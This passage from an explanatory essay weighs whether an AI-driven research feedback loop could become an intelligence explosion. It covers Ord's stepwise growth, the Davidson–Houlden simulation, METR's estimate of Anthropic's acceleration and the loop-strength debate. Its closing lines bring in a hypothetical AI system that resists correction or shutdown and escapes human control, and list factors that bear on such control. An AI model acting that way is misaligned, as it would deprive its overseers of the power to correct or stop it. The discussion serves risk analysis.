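Jones's equation treats progress as continuous, so each small gain in efficiency adds researchers at once. But a company has to design, train and test a new system before that system can help build the next one. Ord compares the loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to get back to the microphone, so the noise gets louder in steps of that length. In AI research, the steps may last months or years.

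If every step takes the same time, growth cannot be singular, meaning that ability cannot become infinite by any given date, because only a finite number of steps fit in before then and each adds a finite amount. Suppose each step takes three months, and the first doubles ability, the second multiplies it by 4, the third by 8, and so on. Ability then grows about 1,000-fold in the first year and 67-million-fold in the second. By the end of the second year it is doubling every 11 days, and the doubling time keeps shrinking towards zero, but ability is still finite at every date.

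Growth like this is super-exponential but does not reach infinity in finite time. In Jones's equation with fixed computing power, super-exponential growth always does, which is why efficiency became infinite after 55 months in the earlier table for r = 1.2. Ord shows that other continuous equations allow super-exponential growth that stays finite, but only in a narrow range. For example, if each AI researcher's output rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers, because they learn a little from one another, their number grows as an exponential of an exponential but stays finite. This kind of growth is no longer a special case when the loop runs in discrete steps. If ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, it would still be finite on every date, even though it might look as if it were approaching infinity.

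Ord proves that growth in steps is singular only if it meets two conditions:

- The turns get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. If they take T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, the sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … has to be finite.
- The gains add up without limit. If they are ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ and so on, the sum ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … has to be infinite.

Easily meeting one condition cannot make up for failing the other. Chalmers's machines whose gains halve each generation would level off at 121.4 even if infinitely many generations fitted into a week. The machines with gains of 10%, 5%, 3.3% and so on have no ceiling, so they would reach infinity if each generation took half as long as the last.

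The roboticist Hans Moravec worked out how quickly the turns have to shorten for their total time to stay finite. If the tenth generation of machines works ten times as fast as the first, and the hundredth a hundred times as fast, a thousand turns take 7.5 times as long as the first turn and a million take 14 times as long. The total grows without limit. If the tenth generation is instead a hundred times as fast and the hundredth ten thousand times, all the turns together take only 1.6 times as long as the first.

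### A floor under the generation time

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described an explosion driven by ever shorter cycles in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years and that this pace depended on the number of computer scientists. Once machines could do the scientists' work, the same money would buy more machines after each fall in cost, and those machines would bring about the next fall sooner.

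Solomonoff measured time from the point when $100 million would buy machines equal to the whole community of human computer scientists. If people then spent $10 million a year on such machines, his equations reached infinity after about 11 years. With ten times the spending, they reached it after 4.6 years. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down as they approach it, but he thought the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

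Ord gives a simpler version, much like Yudkowsky's example of engineers who run on the chips they design. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months. The total is:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Speed therefore becomes infinite at year 4. But the twentieth doubling would have to take two minutes, including the time to design, make and install the new chips.

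Growing difficulty would hardly change this result. The record of Moore's law suggests an r of about 5 for chips. If λ is 1, each doubling takes 57% as long as the one before it, rather than 50%, and growth becomes infinite after 4.7 years. A minimum generation time has a much larger effect. The table shows what happens if no doubling can take less than three months.

| Doublings | Total speed-up | Year reached with no minimum | Year reached with a three-month minimum |
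|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4-fold | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 16-fold | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 256-fold | 3.98 | 4.75 |
| 12 | About 4,000-fold | 3.999 | 5.75 |
| 20 | About 1 million-fold | Two minutes before year 4 | 7.75 |
| Unlimited | Infinite | 4 | Never |

With the minimum, speed doubles four times a year from then on, or 16-fold a year. This is ordinary exponential growth, though far faster than the 1.4-fold a year at the start. If each turn added a fixed amount instead of doubling the total, growth with the same minimum would be linear.

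How quickly a loop can complete one turn depends on what it improves. An AI agent can rewrite its scaffold, the instructions and tools around the model, in seconds. Better training methods take months, and a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. Ord expects the shortest loops to run out of gains quickly because they improve only a small part of the system. AI could make its successors quicker to train, but he thinks training time would eventually reach a minimum.

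### From acceleration to plateau

Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might have four phases. While people do the research, ability grows exponentially at human speed. As AI takes over the research, generation times fall and growth accelerates. Once generation times can fall no further, growth becomes exponential again, now at machine speed. In the last phase, ability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

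How early the last slowdown becomes visible depends on its shape. The standard example is logistic growth, the S-shaped curve of a population that fills its habitat:

Growth rate of A = k × (1 − A/M)

Here k is the growth rate at full speed and M is the ceiling. Growth runs at 99.9% of full speed when ability is at a thousandth of the ceiling, 90% at a tenth, and 50% at half. If ability doubles every three months at full speed, it takes less than ten months to go from a tenth of the ceiling to half of it. A company on this curve would see almost no slowdown until its systems reached a tenth of the ceiling.

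Progress might also slow earlier and more gradually, for example if AI systems became too complicated to improve easily. Growing difficulty of the kind Jones's equation describes can slow progress but cannot produce a plateau by itself.

Progress would not become safe just because it stopped accelerating. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then held steady, each year would still bring what Ord describes as a decade of human-only progress.

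### What could set the ceiling

Ord points out that an intelligence explosion might stop well short of the perfect reasoner that discussions sometimes assume it would produce, and that even a perfect reasoner would have limits. It would still have to do experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game if its opponent started with a large enough advantage, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems such as the weather.

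Physical resources also limit growth. A machine with the resources of all the galaxy's stars, about 200 billion, might be more intelligent than a machine with the resources of one, but it would take a very long time to build because expansion beyond the solar system would be slow. This limit is too high to give people time to react.

Present technology could impose lower ceilings. The best possible silicon chip may do far less computing with a given amount of energy than physics allows, and the best possible neural network may be much less intelligent than the best program that could run on the same chips. A new technology can remove such ceilings. Solomonoff noted that computing had kept getting cheaper only because engineers moved from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits. But such a change can take years, especially if it requires new factories, so even a temporary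 plateau could last for some time.

A lack of training data could hold back some abilities and not others, so that they flatten at different levels. People know much that they have never written down, such as how to handle delicate objects or what everyone in a particular office takes for granted. A system trained without this information might be excellent at mathematics but poor at management.

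The process could also stall early because of a weakness in the AI system that started it. If the AI systems doing a company's research can refine known methods but not invent new ones, they will improve only until those methods are exhausted. A rival that started with a different system might get further. An early stall, a lack of data or the limits of neural networks could each leave AI fairly close to human ability, but nobody has shown at what level any of these would stop progress.

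### A proved limit on matrix multiplication

OpenAI claims to have proved a limit on how far better methods can speed up matrix multiplication, which uses most of the computing power in language models. Matrices are tables of numbers, and the ordinary method takes n³ multiplications for two tables with n rows and n columns, so doubling n makes the work eight times as large. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only about n^2.81 operations, and by 2024 researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. Many of them expected the true minimum to be 2, but OpenAI puts it at 9/4, or 2.25, according to Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

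In October 2026 OpenAI lowered the matrix multiplication exponent to 9/4, or 2.25. Its first proof did not give an explicit method, but *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) soon gave an independent proof that constructs one. On 24 November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that no method can have a lower exponent.

Maier explains that the November paper also gives a minimum for tables of any size. Multiplying two tables with n rows and n columns takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For 10,000 rows, this is about 500 million, compared with a trillion for the ordinary method, so no designer, however intelligent, can reduce the number of multiplications more than 2,000-fold at that size. r is now 0 for the exponent, since no amount of research will lower it further.

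This does not put a ceiling on AI as a whole. The exponent describes how the number of arithmetic operations grows for very large tables, and Maier says the result would not change practical computing. Engineers can still build chips that do each operation faster. The proof also concerns exact answers for arbitrary tables, while AI developers can use approximate numbers or design models that need fewer multiplications. Gundlach's team credited most past gains to the transformer and a better balance between model size and data, which both changed what a model calculates without changing how a computer multiplies.

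The history of the matrix multiplication exponent also shows that a stall can be mistaken for a limit. In August 2026 Google DeepMind set a record of 2.37117, barely below the figure from 2024. Within two months, a new result lowered it to 2.25. In *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), one of the two writers of the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity says he would have started to believe that 2.25 was the minimum if nobody had improved on it in 35 days, but it never occurred to him that anyone would prove that it was.

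### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Nobody has a comparable proof for AI software in general, so forecasters must guess how much room for improvement is left. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, uses such guesses to simulate the whole growth curve. The simulation begins when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The company's computing power then stays fixed, and nobody pauses the work for safety checks.

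Each doubling of software quality changes the time needed for the next one:

Next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

This is the earlier formula for doubling times with p in place of λ. Doubling the AI labour makes progress 2^p times as fast, and p is low because the supply of experiments does not grow. To produce a plateau, Davidson and Houlden make r fall by the same amount with every doubling until it reaches 0 at the limits of software. They chose these ranges for the inputs:

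| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2-fold | 8-fold | 32-fold |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |

A year of progress here means a tenfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better software as if it were extra computing power. Davidson and Houlden assume that recent progress has come equally from better software and extra computing power.

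They ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn from these ranges. In about 60% of runs, at least three years of progress happened in one year, and in about 20%, at least ten years did. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT. In about 40% of runs, three years of progress took four months or less. They think that 30 years of progress in one year would require a fundamentally new approach to AI or extremely large gains in efficiency.

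To illustrate the level this might reach, Davidson and Houlden cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt on the effect of a millionfold increase in effective compute, which is six years of progress. Such an increase might turn 30,000 AI researchers as capable as top experts into 30 million that are much more capable and think four times as fast.

Whether AI makes three years' progress in one depends on both the initial jump in speed and the feedback, and somewhat more on the feedback. If software progress becomes eight times as fast and stays at that speed, one year brings eight years of software progress, which counts as four years of AI progress because software contributed only half of the recent total. But each doubling of software speeds up progress if r is above 1 and slows it if r is below 1. A value well below 1 therefore makes three years' progress in one very unlikely, and a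 value well above 1 makes it very likely. With the central inputs, r falls below 1 and progress begins to slow after software has become about 70 times as efficient, which is a sixth of the distance to its limits. The simulation starts with AI systems that can already replace human researchers, so they are well past that level by the time of the slowdown.

Fitting ten years of progress into one usually requires r to stay above 1 for much longer and software to be more than ten years' worth of progress from its limits. Each new generation of AI must also be trained very quickly, and the simulation sets no minimum training time. In one version, Davidson and Houlden put some software gains towards faster training instead of better AI. The results hardly change, but training time can still shrink as much as needed to keep up with the pace of progress.

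If a full turn of the loop took at least three months, at most four turns would fit in a year. To make three years of progress in that year, each turn would have to bring at least nine months' worth. To make ten years of progress, each would have to bring at least two and a half years' worth, which is nearly as large a leap as the one from GPT-2 to ChatGPT. Leaps of that size every three months are hard to believe unless many improvements can reach AI systems without a new training run.

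### Precise results from guessed inputs

The least certain input is how much software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden first compare AI with human learning. They estimate that a person's brain does about 10^24 calculations in a lifetime of learning, and suppose that training the first AI able to automate research would take about 10^28. Matching human efficiency would then require a 10,000-fold improvement, which they widen to a range of 100-fold to 1 million-fold. They then guess how much better than human learning software could become.

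| Possible improvement on human learning | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| Far more data than a person meets in a lifetime | 10-fold | 100,000-fold |
| A larger share of data relevant to the job | 3-fold | 10-fold |
| Data of better quality | 3-fold | 300-fold |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3-fold | 100-fold |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3-fold | 10-fold |
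| A better learning algorithm | 3-fold | 30-fold |
| Better communication between AI systems | 3-fold | 10-fold |
| All together | About 7,000-fold | About 90 trillion-fold |

They considered the high total extreme and thought that some of the items might overlap, so they reduced it to 10 billion-fold.

In an online discussion of the paper, one reader asked why a better learning algorithm should give a 3-fold to 30-fold gain rather than a 300-fold or 3-million-fold one. The known laws of physics hardly restrict the answer. The reader also worried that the formal model and its percentages would make people think there was much more evidence than there is.

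Davidson replied that the guesses came from conversations with people who knew the subject, and conceded that he had probably understated the uncertainty. But he defended the simulation because it is only four lines long, so anyone can see how an input affects the results and try a different value. The paper calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and advises against putting much faith in the specific numbers. When Davidson raised the highest guess for improvement on human learning from 10 billion-fold to 10^16-fold, the chance of three years' progress in one year hardly changed. The chance of ten years' progress rose by about ten percentage points.

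This is a good defence of the three-year result as far as the limits are concerned. Even the lowest guess leaves room for six years of progress, so higher limits make little difference to whether three years' worth fits into one. But the initial speed-up is partly guesswork too. Five AI researchers gave overall estimates equivalent to software progress ten times as fast, but when they estimated each source of the speed-up separately, the total was equivalent to 28 times.

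A simple economic model gave a factor of about 15, the product of 2.8 from having 30 times as many researchers and 5.5 from their thinking 30 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden chose a cautious figure of 8 because earlier, weaker AI systems might already have found some of the easy improvements.

Their value for r is also partly guesswork. They adjusted the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision much as Eth and Davidson had, then lowered it further to 1.2 because research would have become harder by the time AI took over. A version of the simulation that starts before full automation uses a central value of 1.7, leaves more room for improvement, and gives a 32% chance of ten years' progress in one year.

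How progress slows as software nears its limits is also a guess. In the simulation, r has fallen to half its starting value once software has gone through half the doublings needed to reach its limits. On a logistic curve, growth would still be at almost full speed at that point. Davidson and Houlden say their assumption could easily be very wrong in either direction. Returns might get worse much sooner if further gains require enormous experiments, or they might hold up until software is within a factor of ten of its limits.

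## How strong the loop is today

Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts when AI can replace every human researcher. No company has reached that point, but AI already does enough of the research that outsiders can look for its effect on the speed of progress. The closest examination so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time employees spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

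They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

The published evidence centres on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into this one scale because a single benchmark is of little use once the best models get almost everything right. The best ECI score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of that trend. METR used Anthropic's own version of the index, which also covers models the company has not released.

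On Anthropic's version, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The figures for Anthropic's earlier progress may be too low, which would make 1.9 an overestimate. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' scores are a poor guide to Anthropic's progress.

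METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Taken literally, this means AI's help alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up, though they thought factors other than AI had mattered more in late 2025.

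The result surprised some people who follow the subject closely. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz finds the surprise odd because Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier.

### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. The redacted evidence may not settle the matter, because METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about how to put it together.

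The redactions matter more because Anthropic's public statements were less complete than its private ones. In August its public risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

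Salvaggio is suspicious of the whole exercise. He describes METR as having close ties to the industry and points out that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. A company about to sell shares benefits from appearing to make fast progress. METR does depend on AI companies for access, but Chan and Huamani report in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments. METR also disagreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), judging it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

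### One jump or a steeper trend

In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, from a new and larger family of models. A larger model can raise scores without any help from AI researchers, so some of the speed-up might be a one-time jump. Mowshowitz grants that the public models' scores alone could fit a single jump at Mythos in an otherwise unchanged trend. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out, because including the latest one raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

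In the forum post *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the data quite well. On this reading, progress did accelerate, but by less than on METR's. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and are probably other versions of them, so they add less evidence than two entirely new models would.

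OpenAI's record is similarly ambiguous. In late November METR published an analysis of how well OpenAI's successive models predict text, and it shows a sudden improvement in about March 2026. Another forum user thinks OpenAI was mostly catching up (gw, 2026, *gw's Shortform*). OpenAI had failed for two years to enlarge its main training runs, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it produced around then as two years of research paying off at once. If so, the jump came from a backlog of human ideas and unused computing power, which OpenAI can use only once. The user does not claim to have proved this, but argues that METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

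How well a model predicts text is also an incomplete measure of what it can do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that predicted text about equally well after their main training. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127, and o3 had 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after the main training.

### How much of the work AI does

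Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026). It also reported that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. For May, Salvaggio puts Claude's share of the code at 80%.

Coding is only one part of research. If it takes up 30% of researchers' time, doing it instantly makes research only about 1.4 times as fast. Progress would have sped up far more than twofold if it depended mainly on the amount of code.

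The share of research that Claude leads bears more directly on the loop. Anthropic estimates that it rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Extrapolating from this trend, the writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects Claude to be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and perhaps doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. But his forecast rests on only about half a year of data, people still supervised the work, and Anthropic relied on its own models to rate who was leading it.

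Researchers' impressions of their own productivity are weaker evidence still. Anthropic staff who used an early version of Mythos said it made them about four times as productive, while technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. METR (2026) gave little weight to an earlier Anthropic staff survey because it had few respondents, coarse questions and a framing that could affect the answers. METR's research had also found that people answer such questions inaccurately.

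### Choosing experiments

Lambert and others expect that reliance on human judgement about what to try next will hold back the loop. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic has begun to test this directly by comparing Claude's choices in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models from 2025 did better than the researchers half the time, and the early version of Mythos did better 64% of the time.

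*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments in every case. This separated the choice of experiments from programming skill. The human baseline was the best attempt at each task from a group of 24 experts. Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as that baseline.

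If AI learns 2.3 times as much from the same computing power, the effect on the chip shortage is similar to having 2.3 times as many chips for experiments. The efficiency of the best models has also doubled about every three months since December 2025, so the gains had not begun to shrink by October 2026. They can't continue at that rate for ever, because some questions need a minimum amount of computing power to answer. The researchers also chose the tasks, so the test did not measure how well AI decides which problems are worth studying.

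More work at one stage does not always lead to more results at the end. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. Programmers in ordinary companies still have to decide what to build, check the code and find users. An AI company doesn't need customers before it can use a better training method, but it must check that the method works, so it might also lose some of the gain.

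### The loop in three links

Cunningham and colleagues divide the loop into links that researchers could measure separately. More capable AI adds to a company's research effort, more research effort leads to more efficient algorithms, and more efficient algorithms lead to more capable AI. They describe each link by an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the whole loop:

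Loop strength = gain in research effort from better AI × gain in algorithms from more research × gain in AI from better algorithms

Acceleration sustains itself if the loop's strength is above 1, because each gain in ability leads to a larger one. Cunningham and colleagues measure ability with the ECI and estimate the links as follows.

| Link | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| From better AI to research effort | At most 9% more effort per ECI point | Staff reports of a fourfold gain in productivity |
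| From research effort to algorithms (r) | 1% better algorithms per 1% more effort | Both have roughly tripled every year |
| From algorithms to better AI | 0.065 ECI points per 1% better algorithms | Scores of models trained with different amounts of computing power |

If a new model scores one ECI point higher than the last, it adds 9% to research effort by the estimates in the table. That makes algorithms about 9% more efficient, which adds another 0.56 of a point. For the loop to sustain itself, it would have to add a full point, which would require each point of ability to raise research effort by about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

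The 9% comes from a longer comparison. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made programmers more productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

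A loop that returns less than it receives can still speed up progress a great deal. If one point leads to another 0.56 points, those lead to 0.32 more, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points. In the model, progress therefore settles at 2.3 times its speed without the loop if staff and chips keep growing at their usual rates. The table gives the same calculation, 1 ÷ (1 − strength), for other strengths.

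| Loop strength | Long-run speed of progress compared with no loop |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 5 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 1 or more | Keeps rising |

METR found that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in speed, but a loop strength of about 0.5 would be enough to produce that speedup, so the finding does not mean that the loop sustains itself. A strength of 0.9 would be enough for the tenfold pace Ord describes, and the loop would still not sustain itself.

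### Which links are weakest

The conclusion that the loop falls short depends on uncertain estimates. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient every year. Anson Ho's later best guess is ten times a year, which would make r about 2 and lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%. A 9% gain per point would then be enough.

But tenfold is hard to reconcile with the index. Training compute has grown four- or fivefold a year, which should add 9 or 10 points at the exchange rate in the table. That leaves 4 or 5 of the usual 14 points for better algorithms, or roughly a doubling each year. This check is rough because companies have published little about their training compute since 2024. But if the rest of the model is right, it suggests that threefold is closer than tenfold.

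The link from algorithms to ability has a different weakness. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a better algorithm is equivalent to more computing power, but Gundlach's team found that some algorithms help more in larger training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) imagines a method that improves efficiency by 10% in a small run and fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. A company that compares algorithms over many years would credit researchers with the whole fourfold gain, though part of it came from extra chips. If the company compares them every few months, its training runs hardly grow between measurements, so the error is small. Davidson guesses that AI companies make these more frequent comparisons, so he thinks the problem only slightly weakens the case for an explosion. However, the threefold estimate comes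 from public records that go back many years, so his argument does not apply to it.

The effect of better AI on research effort is the most uncertain of all, according to a METR note by two of the paper's economists. Researchers can estimate it from surveys or from spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite research suggesting that a one-point gain in ECI has about the same effect as running 16% to 35% more AI researchers. How much this adds to total research effort depends on the share of the research budget spent on running AI rather than on salaries and experiments. If the share is 10%, each point adds only 1.5% to 3% to research effort, and the strength of the loop is 0.1 to 0.2. At the 35% figure, running AI would have to take up about half the budget for the loop to sustain itself, and at 16% even the whole budget would not quite be enough.

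No company publishes this share, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The link may be getting stronger quickly, and an average over the past two years could be badly out of date. Cunningham and colleagues make the same point about ability, noting that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They ask companies to publish what they spend on staff, experiments and running AI, and what proportion of technical advances AI produces.

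### Naam's claim that the loop is five to ten times too weak

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam draws a more confident conclusion from the same model in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He accepts that AI is helping to improve AI and expects very fast progress compared with other technologies, but argues that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away.

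In Cunningham and colleagues' model, this means the loop's strength is now between 0.1 and 0.2, well below the 0.56 that follows from their survey figure. Two adjustments can account for the gap. Staff may be less than four times as productive, and their productivity is only part of research effort, since experiments also need chips. By one estimate, researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model. The table applies both adjustments to the same 16-point rise in ability.

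| Gain in staff productivity | Weight of staff in research effort | Extra effort per ECI point | Loop strength | How many times stronger it must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | All of it | 9% | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| 4-fold | One-third | 2.9% | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 2-fold | All of it | 4.4% | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 2-fold | One-third | 1.5% | 0.09 | 10.7 |

The two rows that give staff a weight of one-third almost exactly reproduce Naam's range. So does the calculation from spending, if running AI takes up a tenth of the research budget. His claim is therefore a fair reading of the evidence available in September 2026, and probably a better estimate than 0.56, which Cunningham and colleagues offered only as an upper limit.

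METR's assessment, which came out five weeks later, is harder to reconcile with Naam's range of 0.1 to 0.2. A loop of that strength would make progress only 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast in the long run. If AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, and this lasts, the strength is about 0.4 and would have to rise by a factor of 2.4 to reach 1. With METR's lower figure for all developers, and the same 80% share for AI, the strength is about 0.24 and would have to rise fourfold. Only the lowest of METR's alternative estimates, 1.1, would put the loop below Naam's range. Naam also argued in September that there were no signs of acceleration, which was reasonable given the public data, but METR has since seen data that was not available to him.

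Naam's better reply is that benchmarks exaggerate progress in real research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares two measures of the length of tasks AI can complete with 80% reliability. Forecasters often estimate this time horizon from a model's ECI score, while OpenAI and Google have measured it on work inside their own companies. The estimates from ECI scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's measurements and 41 times as long as Google's.

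A large gap between estimated and real time horizons makes the benchmarks exaggerate the speed of progress only if the gap is widening. If real horizons were always a thirty-third of the estimates, both would grow at the same rate. Naam reports that the gap has widened. OpenAI's measured horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. Four months is a short period, but evidence of this kind could show that METR's 1.9 is too high for real work.

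AI research may also be speeding up while most other work is not. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" abilities, such as improving an algorithm whose results a program can check, from "broad" ones that matter to the wider economy. Narrow abilities are enough to keep the loop going. The researchers also expect some narrow improvements to run out quickly. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast.

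The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reads the evidence in the opposite way from Naam. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says that within three months he went from expecting superintelligence to take most of a decade to expecting AI as good as the best human researchers within a couple of years, or possibly months. He thinks automated research would then fit so much progress into one year that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030. He relies partly on METR's assessment and partly on AI's recent success in fields where a program can check the answers.

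Naam and Patel are partly discussing different periods. Naam's numbers date from when people led most of the research. The loop becomes stronger as AI takes over more of the tasks that hold it back, so those numbers cannot show how strong it would be with no people in it. Patel's case depends on mathematics being a good guide to AI research, but AI experiments are expensive and often give unclear results. Naam admits that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. In their note, the two METR economists see no overwhelming evidence for any of the bottlenecks that might stop an acceleration, and they do not rule out a long and rapid one.

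Noah Smith, an economics writer, published Naam's essay on his blog. In his introduction, he said he was agnostic about an intelligence explosion and unsure how much it matters. He expects AI to be far better than people at most things soon, whether or not an explosion happens. By November, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) had become more doubtful that AI safety discussions should centre on the question.

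### Speeding up once and speeding up repeatedly

METR had only about a year of data from after the October 2025 change, and very different futures can look alike over such a short time. For example, if an index that had been rising by 15 points a year rises by 30 in a single year, that could be consistent with several of them.

| What is happening | Points gained after one year | After two years | After three years |
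|---|---|---|---|
| A single jump of 15 points, then the old trend | 30 | 45 | 60 |
| Steady progress at twice the old rate | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| A rate that doubles every year | 30 | 90 | 210 |

Only the last row shows continuing acceleration. A loop with a constant strength below 1 eventually settles into steady progress, as in the middle row.

A single improvement in researchers' tools isn't enough even to keep progress at twice its old rate. Suppose, as Cunningham and colleagues do, that research effort and the efficiency of algorithms both triple every year, and that researchers don't duplicate each other's work. A company then adopts an AI assistant that doubles its research effort overnight but never improves. Progress is twice as fast at first. But the company uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after a year progress is only 20% faster than it used to be, and after two years 6%. The company's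 lead over its old schedule levels off at about seven and a half months. To keep progress at twice the old rate, it would have to increase its research effort ninefold every year instead of threefold.

A speed-up can also come partly from moving money to a method that had received little. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* described AI's time horizons as growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and attributed the change to spending on reinforcement learning. Companies could increase that spending much faster than their total budget while it was a small share, but once it is a large share, it can grow only as fast as the total. The post's author therefore expected the pace to slow again in 2026 or 2027.

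The same limit applies to the 100-fold rise in the share of OpenAI's research compute that runs coding models. That share must have started at 1% or less, and it cannot grow 100-fold again. Once it levels off, OpenAI can run more AI researchers only by buying chips or making the models use less compute. Any further acceleration has to come from those changes or from models getting better at research. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that this finding depends on.

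## When a system would be beyond human control

Premise (3) of the hopeful argument is that the loop slows before people lose the ability to correct, restrict or shut down a system that resists. There is no fixed level of intelligence at which people lose control, so the premise can't be checked just by asking whether progress flattens below that level. Whether people can stop a system also depends on its aims, what it has access to, how many copies are running and how fast, how good people's defences are, and how much people depend on the system.

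### What control depends on

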